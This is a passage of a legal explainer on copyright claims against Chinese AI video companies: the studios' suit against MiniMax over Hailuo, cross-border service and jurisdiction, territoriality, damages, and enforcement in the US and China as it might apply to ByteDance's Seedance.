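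The Copyright Alliance, whose members include the MPA, explains the copyright owners' position more fully in its October brief. It argues that AI training is not transformative, and that even a transformative use can fail on the other fair use factors. It also insists that judges must decide fair use case by case, which leaves room for some unlicensed training to be lawful, although the alliance clearly doesn't think OpenAI's was.

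### The cases that could settle more

*Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross* are all about text, as is the next major case. OpenAI has asked Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, to rule that its use of books and news articles was fair use. CCIA calls the case the "most important opportunity" to resolve whether AI training infringes copyright. Even if OpenAI won clearly, the studios could still argue that a model that generates their characters is different.

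ByteDance may learn more from cases about images and music. Artists are suing Stability AI and other companies over image generators. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (2025) listed a hearing for 4 November 2026 on whether to decide that case without a trial. Universal Music is suing Suno, which generates songs. According to McKool Smith, the judge in that case gave both sides about three more months to gather evidence after another record company settled.

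The Midjourney case is even closer, because it involves several of the same studios, many of the same characters and a video model. With access to the training data, the studios may also be able to show which films Midjourney copied and where it got them.

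## Can a US court hear a copyright case against a Chinese AI company?

A US court can hear such a case, and one in Los Angeles is already doing so. In May 2026, a federal judge there let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. continue their lawsuit against the companies behind Hailuo AI, a Chinese rival to Seedance. A copyright owner must formally deliver the lawsuit to the company abroad and show that the company has enough contact with the United States for the court to have power over it. At least some of the infringement must also have happened in the United States, because American copyright law does not apply abroad. ByteDance would be easier to sue than most Chinese companies because it has American subsidiaries. But if it trained Seedance entirely in China, the training claim could fail even if the studios proved that it used their films.

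### The complaint against MiniMax

Hailuo makes images and short videos from text prompts. Its developer, MiniMax, is based in Shanghai, and the company's products reach over 157 million people in more than 200 countries and regions, according to TMTPost's *MiniMax Faces Hollywood Lawsuit Amid Rapid Global Expansion, IPO Ambitions*. The studios sued MiniMax on 16 September 2025. One of their lawyers, David Singer, wrote Disney's letter to ByteDance five months later.

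Disney Enterprises' *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) names MiniMax, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT) and Nanonoble as defendants because the studios were not certain how the business was organised. The studios believed SXJT was MiniMax's parent or another part of the same company. Nanonoble is a Singapore company that collects customers' payments and that Apple's app store lists as Hailuo's developer.

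The studios accused all three of copying films to build Hailuo and of supplying users with infringing videos. They alleged that a simple prompt for Darth Vader produced a downloadable clip of him with Hailuo's branding. They also reproduced Hailuo advertisements that featured the Joker, Groot and a Minion. MiniMax already blocked violence and nudity, so the studios argued that it could have blocked their characters too. They had asked MiniMax to stop before they sued.

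According to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Others Allege Chinese AI Company's Copyright Infringement is 'Willful'*, the studios wanted a court order against further infringement and up to $150,000 for each work. TMTPost put possible damages at hundreds of millions of dollars, though even $200 million would require more than 1,300 works at the maximum rate. The MPA's Charles Rivkin used the lawsuit to warn AI companies that they would answer for infringement "wherever they are located".

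### Serving a lawsuit in China

A case normally cannot go forward until the plaintiff has *served* the defendant, which means formally delivering the complaint and a court summons. This is required even if the defendant already knows about the lawsuit. For example, MiniMax described the studios' case to investors in its December 2025 prospectus for a Hong Kong share sale while the studios were still trying to serve the company.

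The United States and China both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty on delivering legal papers across borders. An American plaintiff sends translated documents to China's Ministry of Justice, which passes them to a Chinese court for delivery. The treaty permits quicker routes, such as the post, unless the receiving country objects, as China has.

American judges can authorise other methods of serving a defendant abroad if no international agreement prohibits them. Some judges in California have allowed email because the treaty does not mention it. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed on 18 December 2025, in a case that Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi* (2025) summarises. The South Korean owner of the children's song "Baby Shark" had sued dozens of businesses in China over counterfeit merchandise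 and served them by email. Most never replied, and the owner won default judgments against many of them. Two businesses objected to the emails and got the claims against them dismissed. The decision does not bind judges in California, but it makes email risky, because a defendant can object after the plaintiff has spent months on the case.

The studios used the official route to serve MiniMax, and it was slow. The court issued a summons on 27 October, about six weeks after the complaint (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Blumenfeld orders Disney to show cause*, 2025). On 19 December, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld noted that more than 90 days had passed without proof of service and gave the studios ten days to explain why he should not dismiss the case.

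The studios answered on Christmas Eve. Levy (2025), in *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*, reports that specialists in China and Singapore had told them to expect service to take 8 to 24 months. They also argued that the 90-day deadline did not cover foreign defendants. Their argument was strong because the federal rule makes an exception for service abroad, though judges still expect plaintiffs to keep trying to serve the defendants. The case was not dismissed, and in February 2026 the studios were still trying to serve the defendants through the Hague process, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeking service of complaint v. China-based MiniMax via Hague Convention* (2026). The judge scheduled a progress hearing for 8 May. The defendants were in court by 10 April, less than seven months after the studios sued.

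If Chinese officials do not confirm that the court papers were delivered, an American judge may still enter judgment against a defendant who has not appeared, provided the plaintiff has used the treaty's procedure, waited at least six months and made every reasonable effort to get confirmation.

Service should be less of an obstacle with ByteDance. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the Hague Service Convention does not apply when a plaintiff can complete service inside the United States. That plaintiff had served Volkswagen's German parent company through its American subsidiary, which Illinois law treated as the parent's agent. A California appeals court allowed similar service on Yamaha's Japanese parent in 2009. A studio could try to serve ByteDance's parent company through ByteDance Inc., the group's California subsidiary. It could also serve the parent in the Cayman Islands, where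 the parent is registered, without involving the Chinese government. The Beijing companies that employ many of the engineers might still insist on service under the convention.

### Power over a foreign company

*Personal jurisdiction* is a court's power over a particular defendant. A company can face any kind of lawsuit where it is "at home", which usually means where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. Elsewhere, a court can hear only claims connected with what the company did there. Neither MiniMax nor ByteDance's parent company is at home in any American state.

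A foreign company might do a little business in every state without doing enough in any one of them to be sued there. Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge count the company's contacts with the whole country if the claim arises under federal law, as copyright claims do, and no state's courts have jurisdiction over the company. In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant that wants to avoid the rule has to name a state where the plaintiff could have sued it, which few defendants want to do.

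The company's contacts with the United States must result from its own actions. In *Lang Van v. VNG*, a California music company sued the Vietnamese operator of Zing MP3, a music app, for offering its songs without permission. A trial judge dismissed the case because the operator had too little connection with California. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2022 after considering the operator's connection with the country as a whole. The operator had released the app in English through American app stores, and IP Update's *Rule 4(k)(2)* mentions tens of thousands of downloads on Android phones alone.

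A year earlier, the same court had allowed Ayla, a Californian beauty brand, to bring a trademark case against Alya Skin, an Australian cosmetics company. The TMCA's *Influenced by social media marketing the Ninth Circuit finds personal jurisdiction* describes the dispute. Only about a tenth of Alya Skin's sales were to Americans, but it advertised to them on social media and used a company in Idaho to ship their orders. The Ninth Circuit also allowed a copyright case against a video site run from Hong Kong, partly because the site had paid for servers that made videos load faster in North America.

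A US court cannot hear a case against a foreign company just because Americans can open its website. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit refused to hear a case against the Polish operators of a video site even though about a fifth of its visitors were American. The court relaxed its approach in 2025, when a larger panel of its judges let a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify for tracking him online. Under that decision, a company that deliberately does business with Californians cannot avoid being sued there just because it treats customers everywhere else the same way.

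Other appeals courts still want proof of real business. Law360's *The Biggest TM Rulings of 2026* (2026) describes a March decision in which the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, threw out a judgment. The plaintiff had screenshots of foreign sellers' checkout pages offering delivery to Illinois, but no evidence that anyone there had bought anything. A studio suing ByteDance should therefore look for evidence of paying American customers as well as a page with prices in dollars.

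### The arguments and the ruling in the MiniMax case

The studios' complaint lists many of MiniMax's contacts with the United States. Hailuo was available in Apple's and Google's American app stores, had an English website, and charged Americans in dollars through Stripe, a payment company in San Francisco. MiniMax advertised on Instagram and held an event with fal.ai, a Californian AI company. It also used Cloudflare, which keeps temporary copies of videos on servers near the people watching them. Under Hailuo's terms of service, users were to bring any lawsuit in US federal courts or the courts of Singapore. That clause is weaker evidence than it looks because it was written for disputes with users, not film studios.

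In April, the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. MiniMax contested the court's jurisdiction, while Nanonoble challenged the copyright claims themselves, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026) reports that the defendants argued "MiniMax" was just a brand name and so could not be sued. They said SXJT was a real company, but that Nanonoble handled any business with Americans. If the judge had agreed, the studios would have been left with only the Singapore company that took the payments as a defendant, and that company may not be the one that trained the model.

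Nanonoble argued that the studios had registered copyrights in films and series, not in individual characters. It also relied on the location of the training and on *Cox v. Sony*, which the Supreme Court had decided about two weeks earlier. Its most unusual argument was that 52 of the videos in the complaint could not be infringing because the studios' lawyers had made them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026) quotes Nanonoble's reply that "a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright". The article also cites the lawyer Aaron Moss, who pointed out that the complaint included videos that Hailuo's subscribers had posted on Instagram.

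The studios told Judge Blumenfeld that the defendants were trying to "wish away" the claims, according to MLex's *Disney, Universal, Warners say Chinese AI company must face US copyright claims* (2026). He sided with the studios a week before the scheduled hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) dates the ruling to Friday 22 May, but MLex had published a summary by 8 a.m. Los Angeles time that day, so he may have signed it the evening before.

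The studios listed several contacts with the United States, and Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* reports that the judge found one of them, an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark, enough to establish jurisdiction at this stage. Relying on the application makes sense given SXJT's defence. SXJT could argue that Nanonoble ran the app and took the money, but according to the complaint, SXJT itself had filed the MINIMAX applications, which stated that it intended to use the name in the United States for AI services and streaming video.

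Still, a trademark application is a weak basis for hearing a copyright case. A company can apply to protect a name without selling anything under it, and the studios were not suing over the name. The application is relevant because it covered the kind of business they were complaining about. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a Florida law firm's review (Flanagan, Chediak and colleagues, 2026), describes a stronger example, a case against the foreign company Polygroup Macau. Polygroup had registered more than 60 American trademarks and let its sister companies use them to sell products in the US. The court treated the registrations as deliberate engagement with US law.

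SXJT may get another chance to contest jurisdiction. Blumenfeld wrote that there was "competing evidence that must be resolved in Plaintiffs' favor at this stage", according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). If later evidence shows that SXJT had little to do with Hailuo's American business, jurisdiction will depend more on the trademark application than it did in May. If the evidence shows that SXJT controlled Nanonoble, the app sales should be enough to establish jurisdiction.

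Nanonoble's arguments also failed. The judge found that the complaint identified dozens of characters distinctive enough for copyright protection. The judge also accepted the lawyers' own videos as evidence that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". A studio could therefore rely on its own tests of Seedance in a case against ByteDance.

The contributory infringement claim survived *Cox* because of MiniMax's advertising. *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, besides running its own advertisements, MiniMax had sponsored tutorials that showed people how to make clips such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. Blumenfeld considered such promotion an active step to encourage infringement.

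By late June, the two sides were preparing to exchange evidence. The court ruled only that the studios' allegations, if true, would be enough for a case. No court has yet decided whether MiniMax infringed anyone's copyright.

### ByteDance's contacts with the United States

ByteDance has far more contacts with the United States than MiniMax does, but many of them involve TikTok. A studio could not sue ByteDance's parent company in a US court over Seedance merely because millions of Americans watch TikTok, since the claim must relate to the company's US contacts. The joint venture that now operates the American app is also a separate company, so its dealings with Americans do not automatically count as ByteDance's.

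The timing of the launch would help ByteDance. In February, when users made the clips that the studios complained about, ByteDance officially offered Seedance 2.0 only in China, and people elsewhere bought Chinese accounts from resellers. Under a 2014 Supreme Court decision, a court must look at the contacts that the defendant itself created with the place, not those created by other people. ByteDance could argue that it never invited those American users and that some had gone out of their way to get access. A studio's argument for jurisdiction may therefore be weakest for the weeks that produced the best-known examples of infringement.

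In response, a studio could cite ByteDance's own publicity. Netflix alleged that the company's official accounts advertised Seedance to an international audience with *Bridgerton*-style clips. If that is true, ByteDance was promoting the model outside China, whether or not foreigners could officially use it. The studio would need to show that the posts were aimed at least partly at Americans.

ByteDance's position weakened once it sold the model abroad through CapCut, Dreamina and BytePlus. If Americans could pay for Seedance through any of these services, ByteDance would look a lot like the operator of Zing MP3. Selling access to an American company that then offered Seedance to its own customers would also be a contact with the United States, documented by contracts and invoices. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision about Ford cars might help a studio. Ford had to face lawsuits in Montana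 and Minnesota over cars it had first sold in other states, because it advertised, sold and serviced the same models in Montana and Minnesota. By analogy, if ByteDance had built a regular business selling Seedance to Americans, a studio might not have to trace each infringing clip to an American sale.

A studio would also have to choose the right company to sue. ByteDance Inc. is easy to sue in California, but it is liable only for what it did itself or helped others to do. One company in the group may have trained the model, while another ran the app and a third collected the money. ByteDance could then argue, as SXJT did, that the American contacts belonged to another company. Judging by the MiniMax ruling, it would help to show that the parent company did something in its own name, such as filing a trademark application, signing an app store contract or approving a launch in the American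 market. A trademark for Seedance would be much more useful than one for TikTok.

ByteDance is already defending Ted Entertainment's scraping lawsuit in California. That doesn't mean it has agreed to be sued there over Seedance, but it makes ByteDance less likely to ignore a Seedance lawsuit entirely. ByteDance also has plenty of assets and business in the United States, so it has more to lose by ignoring an American court than a small seller of counterfeit toys does.

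### Where does the infringement take place?

Even when a court has power over a company, US copyright law covers only infringement in the United States, a rule called *territoriality*. The leading Ninth Circuit decision is *Subafilms*, from 1994. Executives in the United States had authorised the sale abroad of videocassettes of the Beatles' animated film *Yellow Submarine*. The court ruled that giving permission in California for something that happens entirely in another country does not infringe US copyright.

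Nanonoble relied on *Subafilms*, arguing that Hailuo's models were trained outside the United States. The argument is strong if the facts support it. Downloading a film to a computer in Beijing, cutting it into clips there and training a model on them would all be copying in China, even if the film was American and the studio lost money in Los Angeles. Getty Images faced the same problem in London, where in 2025 it dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image model because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom.

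Blumenfeld let the training claim continue, but that does not mean he ruled that American law covers training in China. Loeb & Loeb's account of his decision does not mention where the training took place, and at this stage he had to assume that the studios' allegations were true. The exchange of evidence should show where MiniMax downloaded, stored and processed its videos, and Nanonoble can then raise the argument again.

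A studio could avoid the problem by finding a copy that ByteDance made in the United States. ByteDance's research team, Seed, has laboratories in the United States, China and Singapore. If an employee in California downloaded films for the training collection, or if the company stored them on rented American servers, that copying would fall under US law. There is no public evidence that either happened. If a court decided that the trained model was itself a copy of the films, installing it on a server in Virginia would also be copying in the United States, wherever the training had taken place.

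A studio that found a single unlicensed download in California might use two Ninth Circuit decisions to claim a share of what ByteDance earned from Seedance worldwide. In 1992, the Los Angeles News Service filmed rioters attacking a lorry driver, and a news agency copied the footage in New York before sending it to broadcasters abroad. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1998 that the owner could recover money for the foreign broadcasts too, because they resulted from a copy made in the United States. It later limited this recovery to the infringer's profits, excluding the owner's losses abroad. The studio would still have to show that ByteDance's profits came from the California copy, which would be very difficult for one film among perhaps millions of clips.

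The output claim fits US law much better, since the customer may be in the United States. The best precedent involves a Polish broadcaster, Telewizja Polska. It had sold another company the exclusive right to show certain programmes in North and South America and was supposed to block American viewers from its own website, but it let them watch 51 episodes. The broadcaster argued that it had infringed nothing in the United States because its servers and staff were in Poland. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, because performing a film under the Copyright Act includes showing its images, and the images had appeared on American screens. The broadcaster had to pay $60,000 per episode, or about $3 million.

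By this reasoning, ByteDance could infringe in the United States by streaming a Spider-Man clip from Singapore to a viewer in Chicago. The comparison is closest for a public gallery of clips. For a clip sent privately to one customer, the studio could instead base its claim on the copy the customer downloads, or on temporary copies on American servers. This is why the studios' complaint against MiniMax discusses Cloudflare in such detail. If a delivery service stores Hailuo's clips near American viewers, copies exist in the United States even if the model runs in Shanghai.

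Bloomberg Government noted in 2025 that the studios' lawsuits emphasised outputs, whereas most earlier cases against AI companies were about training. That emphasis was mainly tactical against Midjourney, which is American, but it may determine whether the studios have a case at all against a Chinese company. They also have good reason to keep the training claim, because it gives them grounds to demand records of what the company copied and where.

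### If Seedance is blocked in the United States

Suppose ByteDance offers Seedance in Brazil but blocks Americans from using it. A Brazilian user makes a clip of Superman and posts it on X, where thousands of Americans watch it. Showing the clip in the United States probably infringes Warner Bros.'s copyright, but ByteDance generated it abroad for a foreign customer and did not send it to any American. The studio could ask X to remove the clip or sue the person who posted it. To hold ByteDance liable for the American showing, the studio would have to prove under *Cox* that ByteDance intended such infringement, and blocking American users is good evidence that it did not.

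The answer would be different if ByteDance showed the clip on its own website or used it in an advertisement that Americans could see. If the Brazilian posted it on TikTok and the American joint venture left it up, ByteDance would not necessarily be responsible for the failure to remove it.

Some Americans would get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. ByteDance could then cite a 2017 case against Youku, a Chinese video site. A federal judge in Washington dismissed a copyright claim over three Taiwanese films because Youku had not aimed its service at Americans, even though people in the United States had been able to watch the films. This defence would be less convincing if ByteDance accepted American bank cards from VPN users, sent them advertisements in English or knew that the block hardly worked. Telewizja Polska, which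 also had a system for blocking Americans, lost its case because it had given them access.

Blocking American users would not protect ByteDance from claims over what it did before the block. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue over an infringement, so a studio with proof that ByteDance supplied clips to Americans in 2026 could wait until 2029. But US copyright law would largely not cover the later conduct of a company that trained its model in China and successfully blocked Americans from using it. The studios would have to sue under the laws of the countries where the company trained or sold its model.

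## If ByteDance lost in a US court, how could the ruling be enforced?

A studio that won in a US court could collect money from ByteDance's American assets, and the judge could order the company to stop supplying infringing videos to Americans. The ruling would be much harder to enforce in China. Chinese courts have started to enforce some American judgments, but their main guidance excludes intellectual property cases. To change how ByteDance runs Seedance in China, a studio would probably have to sue there. Chinese courts have held at least two AI platforms liable for pictures of a famous character, but each platform had to pay less than $5,000.

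### What a judge could order

An *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it, would probably matter more to the studios than damages. A judge could order ByteDance to block certain characters, or to keep Seedance out of the United States until it had done so. But winning wouldn't guarantee an injunction. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision about eBay, the winner has had to show, among other things, that money could not make up for the harm. ByteDance could point out that Disney agreed to let OpenAI's users make videos of its characters, which suggests that money could compensate Disney. Disney could reply that it chose OpenAI and set the terms.

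If ByteDance disobeyed an injunction, the judge could hold it in contempt and fine it for each day it continued. But the order would have to specify what ByteDance must not do, which is harder for a video generator than for a shop selling pirated discs. It would be easy to check whether ByteDance was obeying a ban on prompts containing "Darth Vader", but users could still describe him or upload his picture. A broader ban, covering every video that resembles him, would be almost impossible to obey perfectly.

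A copyright owner can recover its actual losses, such as an unpaid licence fee, plus any profits the infringer made from the infringement, or it can choose statutory damages, which follow a fixed scale (Sprigman, 2022). To claim profits, according to a congressional report reproduced by Justia, the owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then prove its costs and how much of the profit came from sources other than the infringement. Courts still expect the revenue to have some connection with the infringement, so a studio couldn't just present ByteDance's worldwide sales. ByteDance would also argue that customers paid for the quality of the model rather than for characters such as Spider-Man.

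The profits may be small in any case. One outside company charges $0.30 per second for Seedance 2.0. At that price, a million 15-second clips would bring in $4.5 million before costs, and only some of them would show a studio's characters. The studios would probably recover more through statutory damages.

### What the damages could add up to

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024) allows one award per work, up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, however many times the defendant infringed the work. A studio would get one award for a *Spider-Man* film even if users made a thousand clips that copied it and several ByteDance companies were jointly liable. A clip of Superman fighting Thanos could lead to two awards, because it copies two works.

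If the studios proved that ByteDance had wilfully infringed 1,000 films and television episodes, they could receive at most $150 million in statutory damages. They would need to have registered the works in time, since these damages are generally unavailable for infringement that began before registration. ByteDance had revenue of about $120 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta*, which relays figures from the technology news site The Information. At that rate, ByteDance takes in $150 million in about five and a half hours. Its net profit was about $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, so it would earn $150 million in profit in about 33 hours. Even the $1.5 billion maximum for 10,000 works would equal about two weeks' profit.

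Juries don't have to award the maximum. The jury in *Cox v. Sony* awarded $1 billion for 10,017 songs, or just under $100,000 each, before higher courts threw the award out. At that rate, 1,000 works would cost ByteDance about $100 million.

The studios would also find it hard to reach 1,000 works through the output claim alone. Darth Vader appears in several films, but ByteDance could argue that a clip of him copies only the film that introduced him. The letters of February 2026 named a few dozen characters and series at most. The training claim could involve far more works, because every film that ByteDance copied into its training collection would count. Television could add many more, since courts can treat each episode as a separate work. Columbia Pictures once won $31.68 million from the owner of some television stations after a jury awarded $72,000 for each of 440 episodes. The largest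 possible award therefore depends on the training claim, which is the hardest to bring under American law because it could fail if ByteDance did all the copying in China.

### Collecting in the United States

If ByteDance refused to pay, the studio could ask the court to seize its American property, take money from its bank accounts and intercept payments other companies owed it. The main difficulty would be finding property that belonged to the right company. The law treats ByteDance's parent company in the Cayman Islands and its Californian subsidiary, ByteDance Inc., as separate, so a judgment against the parent doesn't automatically allow a studio to take the subsidiary's money. The studio could try to seize the parent's shares in its American businesses, or try to persuade a judge that the companies were separate only on paper. It would be simpler to sue every company in the group that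 took part in the infringement.

ByteDance's money in China would be out of reach even if its bank had a branch in Manhattan. New York courts treat each branch of a bank as a separate entity when enforcing judgments, so an order served on a Chinese bank's New York branch doesn't freeze an account in Beijing.

App stores could be a better source of money. Apple and Google collect customers' payments and pass most of each one to the developer, and a court could redirect what they owed to a ByteDance company that had lost the case. Cloud hosts usually receive money from their customers, so a studio would have little to collect from them. Hosts matter more for an injunction, which also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the defendant break it. A host that kept running Seedance for Americans after learning of the injunction would risk violating it. US copyright law limits what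 judges can demand of qualifying hosts, but judges can still order a host to close an infringing customer's account.

Although ByteDance has reduced its stake in TikTok's American business to 19.9 per cent, a studio could still try to collect from that stake. It couldn't take the new joint venture's own money, because the venture is a separate company. The venture is a limited liability company, so a creditor would usually get the right to receive ByteDance's share of any profits it paid out, but no vote on how to run it. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, describes ByteDance as licensing TikTok's algorithm to the venture. If the venture pays for that licence, a studio could try to intercept those payments too.

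ByteDance kept the business that collects revenue from TikTok's American app, 董 reports, and it has been expanding TikTok's online shop in the United States. More than 30 per cent of ByteDance's revenue in the first half of 2026, or over $36 billion, came from outside China, most of it from TikTok. That figure covers every foreign country, not just the United States. With this much to lose, ByteDance would probably pay a $150 million judgment rather than have a court seize its property and intercept its income.

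### Would a Chinese court enforce the judgment?

A Chinese court needs a legal basis for enforcing a foreign judgment, which can be a treaty or *reciprocity*, the principle that each country's courts will enforce the other's judgments. China's treaties with 35 countries, including France and Russia, cover judgments, but it has no such treaty with the United States, according to China Justice Observer, a website about Chinese law. An American studio would therefore have to rely on reciprocity.

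This used to be almost hopeless. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global* cites a count of 32 foreign judgments that Chinese courts recognised between 2016 and 2025, compared with two in the previous ten years. Three American cases show how this has changed:

- In 2020, a court in Ningbo enforced a US judgment against a man who lived and owned property in the city.
- In 2025, a court in Wuxi enforced a $73 million judgment from California, as ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025) reports. The article calls it the first enforcement of a US judgment based on reciprocity, but the Ningbo ruling came five years earlier.
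- Shanghai's high court has upheld the recognition of a Delaware judgment of more than $44 million for securities fraud. Han Kun, the law firm that won the case, describes it as the first to rest on "legal reciprocity". Under this test, it is enough that American law would allow the enforcement of a Chinese judgment, and nobody has to find an example of an American court doing it.

None of these cases was quick. The Californian court made its award in 2016, and the Wuxi court refused to enforce it in 2017 because it was not yet final. The Shanghai case took seven years from the application in 2019.

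Copyright is a further obstacle. China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, set out the modern approach to reciprocity in its 2021 Conference Summary. Article 33 excludes judgments about intellectual property, bankruptcy, unfair competition and competition law because of their "geographical attributes and particularity". A copyright exists separately in each country, so Chinese judges have some reason to be wary of foreign copyright rulings. The Hague Judgments Convention, an international treaty that China has not joined, also excludes intellectual property.

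China Justice Observer explains that conference summaries guide judges without binding them, and Article 33 only takes these cases outside the document's rules, so the exclusion is not quite a ban. In December 2024, a Beijing court enforced two South Korean judgments about trademarks, with the Supreme People's Court's approval. But that dispute was over a contract, according to Yu (2025) in *Positive Cycle*. One Korean company had agreed to transfer 38 Chinese trademarks to another, then took the payment and kept the trademarks. The Korean courts ordered it to hand them over without deciding whether anyone had infringed a trademark, whereas an American court would have to decide whether ByteDance had infringed a copyright.

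A studio that got past Article 33 would still need approval from the top. In reciprocity cases, the local court must send its proposed ruling up through the higher courts, and the Supreme People's Court has the final say. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) lists five grounds for refusal:

- the foreign court lacked jurisdiction under Chinese law
- the defendant did not receive a proper summons or a fair chance to be heard
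- the winner obtained the judgment by fraud
- another court has already decided the same dispute
- enforcement would violate China's basic legal principles or public interest

Serving ByteDance's parent through its Californian subsidiary may satisfy an American judge, but ByteDance could challenge that service in Beijing under the second ground. The challenge might fail, because the Shanghai courts recognised the Delaware judgment despite a similar objection about the Hague Service Convention. ByteDance could also object to damages far above the studio's real losses. The 2021 summary lets judges refuse to enforce the excess, and although it does not formally cover copyright cases, a court might apply the same idea to one.

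The studio might find it easier to enforce a judgment in the Cayman Islands, where the parent company is registered, or in Hong Kong or Singapore if ByteDance has assets there. Courts in these places generally enforce a final foreign judgment for money without reopening the case, provided the defendant was present in the foreign country or agreed to take part in the case. Defending the case on its merits in California would usually count as agreeing to take part. But these courts would not normally enforce the injunction.

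### Suing ByteDance in China

The alternative is to sue in a Chinese court from the start, since its orders would directly bind the companies that run Seedance there. This would also avoid the territoriality problem, because Chinese law plainly covers training and video generation in China.

China and the United States both belong to the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty. Each member must protect works from the other members as it protects its own, without requiring registration. American studios can therefore sue in China over *Star Wars*. They can probably sue over *South Park* too, although China has blocked the series. Chinese law once denied copyright to works that the government had banned, but China changed the law in 2010 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

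Foreign copyright owners can win in Chinese courts. The Belgian artist Christian Silvain sued Ye Yongqing, a Chinese art professor who had copied his paintings, and won RMB 5 million (about $700,000). National Law Review reports that Ye also had to publish an apology, which appeared in a Chinese legal newspaper in January 2025, more than five years after the case began.

The closest precedents for Seedance concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. According to Linklaters' *China*, the claimant in the first case was a Shanghai agency with the exclusive Chinese licence for the character. The defendant ran a website with a chatbot and an image generator, which produced pictures of Ultraman when users typed his name. On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled that the website had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes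 this as direct liability, on the grounds that the system itself had generated the images in response to users' prompts. The court ordered the company to take technical measures to stop making such pictures and to pay RMB 10,000 (about $1,400). The company had bought the image generator from a supplier, so the court did not consider whether the training was lawful.

The Hangzhou Internet Court decided the second case on 25 September 2024. This platform offered *LoRA models*, small add-ons that teach a large image model to draw a particular character or style from a few examples. Anyone could train one on the website, and Ultraman appeared in the platform's recommended material and in a section called "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025). The court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement and ordered it to stop and to pay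 RMB 30,000 (about $4,200). The company appealed and lost, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The two courts disagreed about who makes the copy, a question American courts have yet to settle for AI. According to Chambers, Chinese courts now generally avoid holding a platform directly liable for what its users generate, unless it supplied infringing training data, directly controlled how the content was made or colluded with users. ByteDance could fall under the first exception if it trained Seedance on infringing material because, unlike either Ultraman defendant, it built the model and chose the data.

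These sums would be negligible for ByteDance, but Chinese courts can award more. If a court cannot determine the losses or profits, it can award up to RMB 5 million. For deliberate and serious infringement, it can multiply the proven losses or profits by up to five. New guidance from the Supreme People's Court, in force since 1 May 2026, clarifies how judges should identify intent and choose the multiplier for these punitive damages (National Law Review, 2026). Judges may still be reluctant to punish AI companies. Wolters Kluwer's *Awaken, the warrior of light* links the low award in Guangzhou to the court's reasoning about AI's strategic importance.

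### Chinese law on training

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so Seedance has been subject to them since its launch. They require providers to use training data "with lawful sources" and not to infringe intellectual property (quoted in Xinmin Weekly, 2025). This could help the studios, but the rules don't specify whether a film downloaded without a licence has a lawful source. In the Hangzhou case, the court treated the training as fair use and refused to order the platform to delete Ultraman from its data, according to the China chapter of Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026). A studio that asked a Chinese court to order its films removed from Seedance's training data would have to explain why its case was different.

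The Supreme People's Court chose not to settle the matter in its first guidance devoted to disputes about AI, published on 7 September 2026. Li Jian, one of the court's senior intellectual property judges, told reporters that opinions were too divided on unlicensed training and on whether AI output can have copyright (孟, 2026, *最高法发布重要《意见》*).

Commentary by the judges who drafted the guidance describes a disagreement like the American one, and *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) summarises both sides. Supporters of unlicensed training compare it to human learning and argue that a developer could not realistically get permission from millions of scattered owners. Opponents reply that models sometimes reproduce their training material or compete with it, and that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment. They also argue that none of the existing exceptions in Chinese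 copyright law covers training. This could be a serious problem for ByteDance, because Chinese law traditionally lists the permitted uses, whereas American judges weigh four open-ended factors. The Supreme People's Court also revised its wider guidance on copyright, including fair use, from 1 September (Lexis China, *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes*, 2026), but its AI guidance a week later left the training question undecided.

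The September guidance does help copyright owners get evidence from AI developers. An owner must first show that the AI service generated the video and that the video is substantially similar to the owner's work. If the developer then denies infringement, it must produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Warner Bros. Discovery demanded some of this information from ByteDance in February. A studio could type "Superman" into Doubao in Beijing, record the result and, if ByteDance denied infringement, ask a Chinese judge to order it to produce this evidence.

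How well this works will depend on the judges. Zhao points out in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance is a policy document that carries considerable weight in practice but does not create new law. The guidance makes fault the general test for harm caused by AI, partly to avoid discouraging a young industry. In copyright cases, judges should consider who supplied the training data, what precautions the company took and how much it earned. Better filters would therefore help ByteDance in China, and a record of ignoring the studios' letters would hurt it.

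### Pressure from governments

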